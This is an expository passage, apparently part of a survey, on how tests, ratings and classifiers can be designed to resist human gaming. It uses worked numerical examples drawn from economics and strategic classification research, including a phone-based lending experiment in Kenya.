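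Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that the best test, even when limited to three grades, always gives the buyer at least half of what they would get with perfect information. In their numerical analysis, three grades achieve at least about 80 per cent of what a continuum of grades does. Most of the benefit therefore comes from moving from two grades to three.

A designer could run the three-grade test by measuring every item accurately and blurring the results before publishing them. The designer could also assign items at random to one of two pass/fail tests and tell the buyer which test each item took. Two-thirds of items would take a perfectly accurate test. The other third would take an easier test, which every good item and three in seven bad items would pass.

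The case for extra grades is strongest when gaming is easy. If the effort of disguising an item equals or outweighs the benefit of approval, the agent has no reason to disguise it, and an accurate pass/fail test is best.

The argument also holds only if the buyer can find out how much gaming there is and the agent suffers when a grade loses its value. With many items, the buyer can work out the amount of gaming from the results, since 30 high grades where there should be 20 would reveal it. A car maker or a bank with hundreds of items under test does suffer when a grade loses its value. But a single student among thousands can cheat without noticeably changing what an A means, so extra grades would not deter that student in the same way.

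### When the buyer cannot see the gaming

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022), the version published in *Econometrica*, assumes that the buyer cannot see how much the agent games the test, whereas the 2018 model assumed that she could. The cost of gaming rises with the size of the lie. The buyer interprets each grade according to the amount of gaming she expects. If the agent secretly does more, her interpretation stays the same, so the grade keeps its value and extra passing grades do not deter gaming. The designer can therefore replace any test with one that reports only "approve" or "reject" without making anyone better or worse off. If gaming costs nothing, no test gives the buyer useful information, but in the 2018 model she could still get at least half the value of perfect information.

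When gaming is costly, the best test sets a stricter standard than the one the buyer cares about. Suppose a regulator wants to approve only cars that meet an emissions limit. A car's score is the margin by which it beats the limit, so cars at 0 or above comply. Scores are spread evenly from −3 to 2. Approval is worth 1 to the maker, and faking an extra d points costs γd/(1 + d), where γ measures how hard faking is. These numbers come from one of Perez-Richet and Skreta's illustrations.

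If γ is 2, the regulator can require a score of 1, like the higher pass mark in the earlier exam example. Faking one point costs exactly 1, so only makers of compliant cars fake the score they need to pass, and every decision is correct. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" because it serves the regulator's purpose. It can cost the makers more than half of what they would have gained under perfect information.

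If γ is 1.3, raising the standard is no longer enough. Even if the regulator demands the highest score, 2, the maker of a car that falls just short of the limit can fake it at a cost of about 0.87 and come out 0.13 ahead. The regulator can remove this temptation by approving such cars about 13 per cent of the time on their honest scores. The chance of approval falls for worse cars and reaches zero at a score of about −1.3. If γ is only 1, the regulator also has to reject a fifth of the compliant cars at random, because a higher chance of approval at the top score would tempt makers of much worse cars to fake it.

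These tests have only two outcomes, but when faking is fairly easy, the chance of approval rises gradually with the honest score, as in the lotteries that Braverman and Garg studied. The regulator still needs a fine measurement to run the lottery, even though the maker sees only a yes or a no.

Perez-Richet and Skreta also consider a designer who can detect gaming. The earlier argument then applies, and tests with more than two grades do better unless faking is already hard enough for two grades to give perfect decisions. The improvement is largest when faking is easy. In this model, a regulator who cannot detect manipulation gains nothing by splitting "pass" into several grades.

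### Leaving some cases undecided

A designer can also add a third outcome by declining to decide, as when a bank sends a doubtful application to a human reviewer. In *When In Doubt, Abstain*, Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) study a designer who has a fixed pass/fail rule and can choose which cases to leave undecided. Each undecided case adds c to the designer's loss, and each wrong decision adds 1. They prove that the best choice of undecided cases never leaves the designer worse off than using the rule alone, because the designer can always choose to leave no cases undecided.

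In their main example, honest scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, people with positive scores deserve to pass, and the pass mark is fixed at 0. Suppose that faking one point cancels out the benefit of a pass. Without abstention, everyone between −1 and 0 fakes their way to a pass, so a quarter of all decisions are wrong. Now suppose the designer abstains on scores between −1 and 1 and sends them to review. Deserving people between 0 and 1 fake a score of 1 and pass. Undeserving people would lose more than they gain by faking a 1, so those between −1 and 0 go to review. If a wrong decision adds 1 to the designer's loss and a review adds 0.2, the average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.05.

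Decisions improve because people now need a 1 to pass. Moving the pass mark to 1 would make every decision correct without any reviews, so the undecided band is a second-best substitute for a higher cutoff. The band is useful to a designer who has to work with somebody else's rule. It should also help when scores are noisy and a reviewer can learn something the score does not show, although the example excludes this case by assuming that honest scores are perfectly accurate.

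Alkarmi and colleagues also report that abstention can deter gaming if gaming is hard enough to affect behaviour but not so hard that nobody attempts it. An agent gains no more from an undecided case than from a rejection, so abstention doesn't give it another outcome to aim for.

### Testing only for success or only for failure

Employers often assess people over months and can decide as they go what kind of evidence to look for. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer with a new worker on probation. Good workers always make an effort. Bad workers can imitate them, at a cost of c per unit of time. The employer chooses how often effort produces a pass, which leads to a permanent job, and how often slacking produces a fail, which leads to dismissal. Keeping someone on probation costs the employer money.

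The employer learns nothing if bad workers imitate good ones, so the test must be weak enough that they don't bother. Let H be the value to a bad worker of getting the job, F the value of being fired, and V the value of remaining on probation. If passes arrive at rate p and fails at rate f, imitation brings a chance of gaining H − V and avoids a chance of losing V − F. A bad worker will not imitate as long as

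p(H − V) + f(V − F) ≤ c.

Cetemen and Dilmé call this an information budget. Suppose H is 1, F is −1 and c is 0.3. If a bad worker has poor prospects, with V at −0.5, the employer could test for passes at a rate of up to 0.2 or for fails at up to 0.6. Such a worker has little to lose from dismissal, so the threat of it gives them little reason to imitate a good worker. If V is 0.5, the limits are 0.6 for passes and 0.2 for fails, because the worker has little to gain from a pass.

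The value of the information also rises in proportion to the two rates, so it is usually best to put the whole budget into one of them. Cetemen and Dilmé find that at almost every point in probation the employer tests only for passes or only for fails. If the employer uses probation at all, it gives permanent jobs only to good workers and dismisses only bad ones, but these decisions take longer. Testing for passes identifies good workers sooner and leaves bad ones waiting, while testing for fails does the reverse. When imitation is cheap and probation expensive, the employer does better to decide immediately without testing.

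This result depends on the employer being unable to commit. An employer who could commit would choose a test at the start and keep it unchanged, even after becoming nearly certain about the worker. The result also depends on each worker's type being fixed. The employer wants to find out who is good, and in the model gains nothing from the work a bad worker might do to look good.

### Ratings meant to encourage effort

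Ratings can also be used to make people work harder. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2026) studies a seller whose effort affects a noisy result, such as delivery quality. A platform observes the result and commits to a rule for reporting it. Buyers then pay what they expect the product to be worth. In the main model all sellers are alike, so the rating matters only through the effort it encourages.

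When the platform merges several results into one grade, buyers pay the average value of everything with that grade. Saeedi and Shourideh consider ratings under which a better result never reduces a seller's expected pay. Under fairly mild technical conditions, the best such rating reports results exactly on some stretches of the scale and merges them on others, without assigning grades at random.

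A platform that wants as much effort as possible can work out which results to merge by ranking all results from worst to best and plotting how much a little more effort raises the chance of finishing above each rank. If this curve is concave, meaning it bends downwards throughout, the platform should report every result separately. If part of the curve dips below a straight line joining two of its points, the platform should merge the results between those points into one grade.

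To see why, suppose a seller's result is worth 0, 50 or 100 to buyers, each with probability one third. The table shows how much a little extra effort raises the seller's expected pay under three ratings, depending on how effort changes these probabilities.

| Change in the chances of 0, 50 and 100, in percentage points | Exact results | Bottom two merged | Top two merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, 0, +2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
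| +1, −3, +2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| −2, +3, −1 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 1.5 |

In the top row, the better a result is, the more effort raises its likelihood. Economists call this the monotone likelihood ratio property and usually assume it. Under this condition, Saeedi and Shourideh prove that exact reporting produces the most effort. Merging can only bring the pay for good and bad results closer together, which here always weakens the incentive.

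In the middle row, effort is risky, as in research, where an ambitious project is more likely both to succeed brilliantly and to fail completely. Exact reporting punishes failures that effort makes more likely, so merging the lowest results gives a stronger incentive. In one of Saeedi and Shourideh's examples of risky effort, merging the lowest 56 per cent of results is best, and by their formulas it raises effort by about 22 per cent. In the last row, effort makes results steadier, as in maintenance. Exceptional results are then weak evidence of effort, so the platform should merge the highest results.

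Saeedi and Shourideh suggest that this might explain why the delivery platforms Shipt and Instacart forgive some low ratings, while most Airbnb ratings cluster near the top. They do not test these interpretations against other explanations.

Sellers can also game the test through what economists call window dressing, which improves the result without making the product better. Suppose real work changes the chances of 0, 50 and 100 by −3, +1.5 and +1.5 percentage points, and window dressing changes them by −1, −1 and +2. Under exact reporting, extra real work earns 2.25 and extra window dressing earns 1.5. If the platform merges the top two results, real work still earns 2.25 but window dressing earns only 0.75. Real work mostly prevents failures, while window dressing mostly turns middling results into excellent ones, so merging the top two removes the reward for moving from middling to excellent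 and keeps the reward for preventing failures. The platform cannot tell buyers to pay less for every improvement, but it can hide the differences that gaming affects most.

Each kind of effort in this example satisfies the standard condition, and exact reporting would be best if it were the only kind. Saeedi and Shourideh prove that merging one end of the scale is best whenever higher results become steadily more informative, or steadily less informative, about real work compared with window dressing. Which end to merge also depends on costs. When window dressing is the cheaper way to raise the average result, for many common distributions the platform should merge the top if window dressing also spreads results out more than real work does, relative to its effect on the average. Otherwise it should merge the bottom. When real work is the cheaper way to raise the average, these choices are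 reversed.

Merging grades doesn't help if real work and gaming change the odds of each mark in the same way. Suppose a teacher can raise every pupil's mark by five, either by teaching the subject or by drilling them on old papers. No choice of grades can reward the teaching without also rewarding the drilling, so the platform can only encourage or discourage both together.

### Effort, rank and the middle of the scale

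Dubey and Geanakoplos reach a different conclusion about effort because their students care about rank instead of pay. Suppose a strong student scores 70 without working and 90 with work, while a weaker one scores 50 or 60. With exact marks, the strong student comes first either way and has no reason to work. If the school gives an A for 80 or more and a B for everything else, the strong student has to work to finish ahead, because otherwise both students get a B. This incentive requires students of unequal ability and a cutoff that the strong student can reach only by working. If the strong student can get from 70 to 90 by cheating, the same grades encourage cheating.

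Fairness can justify merging the middle marks into one grade. Saeedi and Shourideh apply their method to two equally large groups of students, one of which finds effort harder, and a designer who wants to help that group. In their example, the best test merges the middle marks and reports those at both ends exactly. Merging the lowest marks would do the most damage to incentives, because very low marks are strong evidence that a student made little effort. If effort is one and a half times as hard for the disadvantaged group, the merged band runs from about the 6th to the 71st percentile. If it is two and a half times as hard, the band runs from the 1st to the 78th.

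A student near the bottom of the band gets the same grade as one near the top, and so gets more credit than the exact mark would give. Saeedi and Shourideh propose this as an alternative to making admission tests optional, which also discards information about the best and worst students. Their example doesn't include gaming, but students or teachers would have a reason to game the cutoff at each end of the band.

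### Grades that people can refuse

Many certificates are voluntary. A firm that expects a mediocre grade may prefer not to apply, and then the public learns very little about it. Harbaugh and Rasmusen show that coarse grades can leave the public better informed because more firms apply.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a firm's payoff is the public's estimate of its quality. Applying for certification costs 40 points. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only firms with a quality of at least 80 apply. The public then estimates an uncertified firm's quality at 40, the average among firms that don't apply. A firm with a quality of 70 would raise the public's estimate by only 30 points if it applied, less than the cost.

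Now suppose the certifier publishes only a pass for firms above 50. The public then expects 75 from a firm with a pass and 25 from a firm without a certificate. The difference is 50 points, so every firm above 50 applies, including the one at 70. The table compares the public's error under these two schemes and a third, which gives a plain pass to firms from 40 to 80 and exact scores to firms above 80.

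| Scheme | Firms that apply | Mean squared error | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 80 and above | 427 | 20.7 |
| Pass/fail at 50 | Above 50 | 208 | 14.4 |
| Plain pass, exact scores above 80 | Above 40 | 107 | 10.3 |

The pass/fail error of 208 is the same as for the school exam in the opening section. Students had to take that exam, and exact scores had no error. Firms can choose not to apply, and exact scores leave four-fifths of them unmeasured. If applying cost only 10 points, firms above 20 would accept exact scores and the squared error would fall to about 7. Pass/fail has the lower error only when the cost exceeds about 31 points.

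Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove more generally that, whenever applying costs something, the most informative scheme is either pass/fail or what they call honours grading (a plain pass combined with exact scores at the top), never exact grading. If the public already knows that some firms come from a better group than others, several letter grades can be best, because each group needs its own pass mark.

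The paper also compares real environmental labels. Only 5 of the 174 voluntary labels with available data in developed countries used exact scores or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels used fine or exact grades. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the product's energy use. The pattern fits the model, but five mandatory labels are a small sample, and governments may prefer detail for other reasons.

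The certifier in this model measures quality perfectly, so we can't tell from the result whether coarse grades resist gaming. A firm with a quality of 48 would gain 50 points of reputation by faking a pass. Under exact scores, it would have to fake a score of at least 80 for applying to be worthwhile.

### Why the models disagree

In the models where fine grades work better, finer information strengthens a useful response. In the 2018 model, buyers who can see the gaming reject the weakest passing grades, and having more passing grades makes the threat of rejection more precise. If buyers can't see the gaming, the extra grades are useless. In Saeedi and Shourideh's model, each difference between results rewards effort under the standard condition. But if window dressing shows up mainly at one end of the scale, exact results there reward the window dressing.

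The strongest arguments for coarse grades have little to do with gaming. Harbaugh and Rasmusen argue that coarse grades attract applicants, and Dubey and Geanakoplos argue that they make strong students compete. Only Saeedi and Shourideh's window-dressing result supports merging grades as a direct remedy for gaming, and it supports merging them only at one end of the scale, with exact reporting at the other.

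Several of these models could apply to the same certificate and imply different grading scales. An environmental label, for example, may be both voluntary and easy to cheat. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's honours scheme and the Perez-Richet and Skreta test both have a single failing grade and finer distinctions among those who pass, so a certifier could plausibly satisfy both aims with a fail, a plain pass and a few higher grades. But if firms reach the highest scores mainly by window dressing, Saeedi and Shourideh's argument implies merging those higher grades. A certifier would need to know where on the scale the gaming occurs before deciding whether to merge them.

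## Giving manipulable data less weight instead of merging categories

Instead of merging grades, a designer who doesn't know where on the scale gaming occurs can make every outcome depend less on the score. This flatter rule is still continuous, and an extra mark changes the outcome by the same small amount everywhere on the scale. Everyone therefore has some incentive to game, but it is weaker than the incentive near a cutoff. For example, a bank can let interest rates vary less with credit scores, and a college can let scholarships vary less with test marks.

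### How much weight to give a score

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how far a designer should go. In their model, each agent has a true quality η, which the designer wants the outcome to match, and a gaming ability γ. The designer announces a linear rule

Y = βx + β₀,

where x is the measured score and β is the weight on it. The effort of faking points rises with the square of their number, and agents with more gaming ability need less effort. Each agent therefore fakes points in proportion to both the weight and their own ability, which gives a score of

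x = η + mβγ,

where m measures how easy the score is to game in general.

The designer's loss is the average squared difference between the outcome and true quality. Let η̂(x) be the best linear estimate of quality from the gamed scores. The loss then splits into two parts:

loss = E[(η̂(x) − η)²] + E[(Y(x) − η̂(x))²].

The first part is the information lost to gaming, which the designer cannot recover no matter how well it uses the scores. The second part is misallocation, the error from giving people outcomes that differ from the best estimate.

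Suppose that quality and gaming ability are independent, each with a variance of 1, that m is 1, and that the designer sets β₀ so that outcomes are right on average. The total loss is then

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from giving people too little credit for real differences in quality. The second is the error from gaming. It rises steeply with the weight β because a higher β makes agents fake more points and also makes each fake point count for more. Halving β cuts this term to a sixteenth.

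| Rule | Weight β | Information lost | Misallocation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best committed rule | 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| Repeated re-estimation | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Naive rule | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A naive designer estimates the weight from scores collected before anyone had a reason to game, and so sets β at 1. The resulting loss is as large as the loss from ignoring the scores and giving everyone the same outcome.

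The designer could then collect new data and re-estimate the weight. Because the scores have been gamed, the new estimate is only 0.5. People game less at that weight, so the next estimate is 0.8, followed by 0.61 and 0.73. The weight eventually settles at 0.68, which is the best weight for the scores people produce under that rule.

A designer who can commit does better still by lowering the weight to 0.59. Lowering it from 0.68 by 0.01 makes agents game less, which reduces the information lost by about 0.006. The rule then uses the scores slightly too little, but the resulting misallocation starts at zero and grows roughly with the square of the change, so this first step adds only about 0.0004. Each further step reduces the information lost by about as much as the first but adds more misallocation than the one before, until the two effects balance at 0.59.

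Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight to commit to is always positive and below any positive weight at which re-estimation could settle. When quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, it is also at least about 79 per cent of the re-estimated weight, however easy gaming is. The model therefore supports reducing the weight moderately, but never ignoring the data.

Their proof compares linear rules only with each other, so it doesn't show that a flattened rule is better than a set of grades. We can make a rough comparison using the exam from the opening section, where half the students add 12 fake marks and the school is left with a squared error of 36. Suppose the number of marks students fake falls in proportion to the weight given to each mark. Re-estimation would then settle at a weight of 0.96 with an error of 32, and committing to the best weight, 0.93, would reduce the error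 to 31. Five letter grades would have an error of 33 even if they stopped all gaming.

Heavier gaming favours grades, provided the grades stop it. If half the students added 24 marks when the score had full weight, the best flattened rule would have an error of about 92, while five grades that stopped the gaming would still have an error of 33. However, the earlier examples give little reason to expect cutoffs to stop gaming.

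### When gaming leaves quality visible

Some gaming doesn't reduce accuracy, and in those cases neither flattening nor merging categories can improve it. The simplest case is when everyone can game equally well, because the designer can subtract the same amount from every score.

Decisions also stay accurate if gaming gets consistently easier as agents' quality rises, as in the economist Michael Spence's classic model of signalling. Suppose that gaming ability rises one for one with quality in the example above. Re-estimation then settles at a weight of about 0.618. An agent who is one point better than another also fakes 0.618 points more, and so scores 1.618 points higher. Multiplying by the weight turns this back into exactly one point, so every outcome is right, although the agents still waste effort on gaming.

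This no longer holds if the scale has a maximum. When many good students reach full marks, the score cannot separate them. Frankel and Kartik show in a simple model that some flattening then helps even if everyone is equally good at gaming.

The opposite pattern is also plausible, since online sellers who buy fake reviews may be the ones who sell worse products. Gaming then narrows the gap in ratings between good and bad sellers. If the correlation between quality and gaming is strongly negative and gaming is mild, the platform needs a weight above 1 to widen the gap again. Even then, the best committed weight is below the one that re-estimation would reach.

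The best weight also depends on the designer's aims. A college might value the ability to prepare for tests because it helps students later. With m at 1 and the two traits uncorrelated, Frankel and Kartik's formula implies that if gaming ability makes up more than about 38 per cent of what the college wants to measure, the college should give the score more weight than re-estimation would give it. A designer who wants people to work harder for the test also has a reason to raise the weight, while one who cares about wasted effort should lower it further.

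### Keeping to a flattened rule

A flattened rule is hard for the designer to stick to. Once agents have responded to a weight of 0.59, the best weight for their scores is 0.74, and switching to it before they could react would cut the loss from 0.289 to 0.258. But agents who expect the switch will game more, and the weight will drift back to 0.68. Braverman and Garg found that randomised rules have the same weakness.

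Competition makes it harder to underuse data deliberately. A bank that underuses credit data is at a disadvantage to banks that use them fully, and the same is true of colleges and test scores. Frankel and Kartik therefore suggest that admissions may become less accurate as competition between colleges grows. A dominant search engine or shopping platform is freer to underuse its data because people game its rule in particular.

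A separate organisation that computes the score can solve part of this problem. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) models an intermediary that sees several features of a person, such as the items in a credit file, and combines them into one number. A lender sees only that number and decides how to use it. People can distort each feature, and only they know how hard that is for them.

Shrinking the whole score does not help the intermediary, because the lender would scale it back up. A linear score based on one feature therefore achieves nothing. If there are several features, the intermediary can change their relative weights, and a lender who cannot see the separate features cannot change them back. Ball finds that the most accurate score gives some features too little weight, to deter distortion, and others too much, so that the score is still right on average.

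In an invented example, a lender wants to predict a borrower's reliability, which has a variance of 1. The lender uses two features, each equal, before any gaming, to reliability plus independent noise with a variance of 1. One is the length of borrowers' credit history, which they cannot change. The other is how much of their credit limit they appear to use, which they shift by three times the feature's weight in the prediction, multiplied by their gaming ability. Gaming ability also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to reliability.

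| Rule | Weight on history | Weight on credit use | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender sees both features and re-estimates | 0.377 | 0.245 | 0.3775 |
| Lender sees only the best score | 0.407 | 0.219 | 0.3743 |
| Lender can commit | 0.393 | 0.215 | 0.3736 |

The score achieves most of what commitment would, and the lender has no reason to depart from it. The total gain is only about 1 per cent here, because the lender can already rely on a feature that nobody can game. Some error remains in any case, and Ball proves in his general model that people's quality cannot be fully revealed in equilibrium if their ability to distort each feature varies in its own way.

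### The Kenyan phone experiment

To choose weights, a designer needs to know how easily people can change each input. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, measured this in Nairobi. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that base lending decisions on how people use their phones, and some borrowers have learned to game them. The researchers built a similar app and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners to keep it on their phones for about 16 weeks. It recorded over 1,000 features of their behaviour, such as how often they called and texted.

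Financial rules prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people for appearing to have a certain trait, such as a high income. They first measured how people responded to rewards. In some weeks, participants received a fixed payment whatever they did. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen reward for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings.

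The researchers used the responses to estimate the cost of changing each behaviour, assuming that this cost rises with the square of the change. By these estimates, texts were much easier to manipulate than calls. A reward of one US cent per action would lead an average person to send about 29 extra texts a week but make only about two extra calls. Manipulation was also twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for someone at the 10th.

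The researchers then built two rules for predicting income, each using three behaviours. They fitted the standard rule to ungamed data with LASSO, a common statistical method that keeps only the most useful inputs. The robust rule also accounted for how people would respond to it.

| Behaviour | Standard weight (cents per action) | Robust weight (cents per action) |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | 0.625 | 0.542 |
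| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0 | −0.121 |

The weight on texts sent fell by 73 per cent, and the weight on calls by only 13 per cent. The robust rule also dropped texts received and used evening texts instead, which are somewhat harder to manipulate.

In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted that they were high earners. Some participants saw only this offer, while others also saw the weights and a calculator that showed how their behaviour would affect their pay. The next table gives the typical error in these payments.

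| Condition | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for gaming | $3.574 | $3.583 |
| Reward offered, weights hidden | $3.549 | $3.525 |
| Reward offered, weights disclosed | $3.675 | $3.484 |

The robust rule was very slightly worse on ungamed data and 5 per cent better once people knew the weights. Across all the traits tested, it was 12 per cent better when the weights were disclosed and 1 per cent better when they were not. Disclosure worsened the standard rule's performance by 17 per cent and the robust rule's by 6 per cent.

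These results favour the robust rule, but the evidence from income alone is weak. Each error measured when a reward was on offer is based on only 74 to 90 weekly observations. The robust rule's error fell when people learned the weights, which is possible in theory but may well be chance. Phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income, so the errors were about as large as the average payment under either rule.

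The experiment also compared the robust rule with a naive one, while Björkegren and colleagues used simulations to compare it with a standard rule that the designer keeps re-estimating. Retraining brought the standard rule's performance close to the robust rule's after about four rounds, but it then declined. For predicting intelligence, the standard rule eventually performed worse than before any retraining.

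Both rules in the experiment were linear, so the experiment doesn't compare reducing weights with merging categories. Björkegren and colleagues also extend their method to decision trees, which sort people into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions. In one simulated example, a standard tree makes an exception for a few people based on a feature that is easy to fake. Everyone who would otherwise be rejected then fakes it, and the tree accepts them all. The tree built with their method allows for gaming and leaves out the exception. Allowing for gaming can therefore lead to a coarser rule when a designer can't gradually reduce an input's weight.

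### Misjudging how easily people can game

A rule tuned to the wrong costs can do worse than one that the designer keeps re-estimating. In the worked case above, where m is 1, a designer who believes that m is 0.5 will choose a weight of 0.77 and lose 0.41. One who believes that m is 2 will choose 0.42 and lose 0.37. Re-estimation loses 0.318 and doesn't require the designer to know m. The committed rule does better only if the designer's estimate of m is between about 0.71 and 1.47.

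Asking experts is a cheap but not very accurate way to estimate these costs. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including academics, local research staff and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The costs implied by their answers were generally too low and had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, rules based on these guesses still predicted one trait substantially better than the standard rule did, and predicted the other about as well.

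Rules that accept or reject people can fail much more abruptly. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that a rule that would be perfect under the assumed costs can do no better than a coin toss if those costs are wrong, however small the error. This is a worst case, because they construct the population to make the error as damaging as possible. It can happen because a slight mistake about how far people will move can put a large group on the wrong side of a cutoff. Under a linear rule with continuous outcomes, the same mistake changes everyone's outcome only slightly.

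Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend listing all plausible assumptions about how much effort it takes to change each input, then choosing the rule whose worst result across them is best. Their method also penalises weight on inputs that people can change easily. Suppose a score adds two inputs with a weight of 1 each. Changing the first by one unit takes 1 unit of effort, changing the second by one unit takes 2, and the effort for a combined change is the square root of the sum of the squared efforts for each input. People willing to put 1 unit of effort into gaming can then raise their score by at most 1.12. Halving the weight on the easier input reduces this maximum to 0.71, while halving the weight on the harder one reduces it only to 1.03.

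This approach suits a designer who has one chance to get the rule right, as with a financial regulation. But it protects the designer only if the list includes the true costs, and a longer list generally makes the rule more cautious.

The rule itself can also change the costs. When American colleges made admission tests optional during the Covid-19 pandemic, demand for test preparation and its price fell, while families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) models a college that knows the weights it chooses this year will affect next year's costs, but not exactly how.

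In their simulations, some of which use real admissions data, the best rule makes somewhat worse decisions in the first year so that it can make better ones in the second. Part of the gain comes from making later gaming harder. The method assumes that the college knows exactly how hard gaming is this year. The Kenyan researchers needed weeks of randomised rewards to estimate this for a few dozen behaviours.

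## Merging cases that people can move between

Putting less weight on a score discourages gaming only if gaming takes some effort. If a clinic can just as easily write either of two diagnosis codes for the same patient, it will choose the one that pays more, however small the difference. The payer can stop this completely by using a coarser rule that pays the same for both codes.

### Mapping the possible moves

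To decide which cases to merge, a designer needs to know which ones people can pass off as others. Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, represent this with a manipulation graph, which has an arrow from input x to input y whenever someone whose true input is x can present y instead. A rule f is manipulation-proof if f(x) ≥ f(y) for every arrow from x to y, so nobody gains by presenting a false input.

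A rule that gives the same outcome to any two inputs joined by an arrow always passes this test. If an agent's true input is x, an arrow runs from x to every other input the agent can present, so all of those inputs earn the same outcome as x. The agent gets f(x) whichever input they present and gains nothing by pretending.

Two cases must be merged when people can move between them in both directions. The test then requires both f(x) ≥ f(y) and f(y) ≥ f(x), so the two outcomes must be equal. If people can move in only one direction, only one of these inequalities applies and the outcomes can differ. Zhang and Conitzer describe bank customers who can hide savings but cannot invent them. A bank that wants customers with large savings can keep its cutoff, because hiding money never helps them qualify. But if a charity wants to help only people with small savings, everybody can qualify by hiding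 money.

The drawback of merging is that the rule ignores every real difference within the merged group. If the rule pays everyone in the group the group's average true value, the mean squared error equals the variance of the true values within the group.

### An example with three diagnosis codes

Suppose a clinic gives each visit one of three codes. An A visit costs the clinic £40, a B visit £60 and a C visit £100, and the payer wants to cover these costs exactly. Code C requires a laboratory result that nobody can fake, but the clinic can swap codes A and B. There are equal numbers of true A and B visits.

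A split rule pays £40 for A and £60 for B, so some clinics code their A visits as B and receive £20 too much. A merged rule pays £50 for either and is wrong by £10 every time. The payer could also keep the codes separate but recalculate the payment for B as the average cost of all the visits that clinics code as B. The table gives the mean squared error over A and B visits only, since C visits always receive the right payment.

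| Share of A visits coded as B | Split, original payments | Split, recalculated payments | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| 50% | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| 75% | 150 | 86 | 100 |
| 100% | 200 | 100 | 100 |

If the payments stay fixed, merging is more accurate when the share of A visits that clinics miscode exceeds the share of visits in the pair that are really B, whatever the difference in cost. The threshold is therefore half of the A visits when half the visits in the pair are really B, and a fifth when only a fifth are.

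A payer who keeps recalculating never does worse by splitting than by merging, and the two do equally well only when clinics miscode every A visit. But miscoding may well spread. When clinics miscode half of their A visits, the recalculated payment for B is about £53, so honest clinics lose nearly £7 on every true B visit. They can make up the loss by miscoding too. Once every clinic codes all its A visits as B, every A and B visit earns £50. Merging from the start would have produced the same payments and kept the diagnosis records accurate.

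With a merged rate, clinics can still choose their patients. At £50 a visit, a clinic gains £10 on each A patient and loses £10 on each B patient, so it has a reason to turn B patients away. Medicare, the American public health programme for older people, faces a similar trade-off over merging severity levels.

### When a finer rule can use the gaming

The codes example suggests that a split rule gains nothing once everyone games it. This is true of accept-or-reject rules in general if anyone who can pass for x can also pass for whatever x can pass for. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) gives a short proof. For any rule, we can write a new rule that accepts, on their honest inputs, the same people the old rule accepts after everyone has gamed it. If x can pass for y, then x can reach every accepted input that y can reach. The new rule therefore never treats y better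 than x, so nobody has a reason to game it.

The result fails when people can exaggerate a little but not a lot. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have fair credit and half have good credit, and the bank wants only the good ones. Fair applicants can pass for good, and good applicants can pass for excellent, but fair applicants cannot pass for excellent. If the bank accepts good credit, everyone gets in and half its decisions are wrong. If it accepts only excellent credit, only the good applicants can get in, and every decision is right. The bank therefore needs the excellent category even though no applicant truly belongs to it. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, point out that no manipulation-proof rule can get every decision right here.

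This is another form of the raised cutoff from the earlier exam example, and it has the same drawback that deserving people must fake something to succeed. Zhang and colleagues prove that when moves do not combine, finding the best rule is NP-hard even with only two outcomes. When moves do combine and everyone ranks the outcomes the same way, an efficient method finds the best manipulation-proof rule that doesn't use lotteries.

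### Long chains of small moves

Merging becomes useless when chains of small moves link every case to every other. Suppose honest exam marks are spread evenly from 1 to 100, students with more than 50 deserve to pass, and any student can shift their mark by one in either direction. A manipulation-proof rule must treat 1 like 2, 2 like 3, and so on up to 100, so it has to pass everyone or fail everyone, and is wrong about half the students. A simple cutoff at 51 would wrongly pass only the 1 per cent of students whose honest mark is 50.

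Lechner and Urner (2022), in *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, use a chain like this to argue against insisting on manipulation-proof rules. They propose counting an error for each person whose honest input the rule gets wrong, or who can move from a rejected honest input to an accepted one. By this measure, the cutoff at 51 has an error of 1 per cent, because students with 50 can fake a pass. A cutoff at 52 gets every final decision right but also has an error of 1 per cent, because students with 51 deserve to pass and have to fake a mark. The higher cutoff would be better only if more students had 50 than 51.

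This measure is also still useful when the graph is slightly wrong. Lechner and Urner prove that a rule's true error is at most twice the error calculated from the designer's assumed graph, plus a term for the difference between that graph and the real one. For each rule the designer is considering, some share of people are rejected and can reach acceptance in one graph but not the other. The extra term is the largest of these shares. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's warning about tiny mistakes in the assumed costs still applies, because such a mistake can make this term large.

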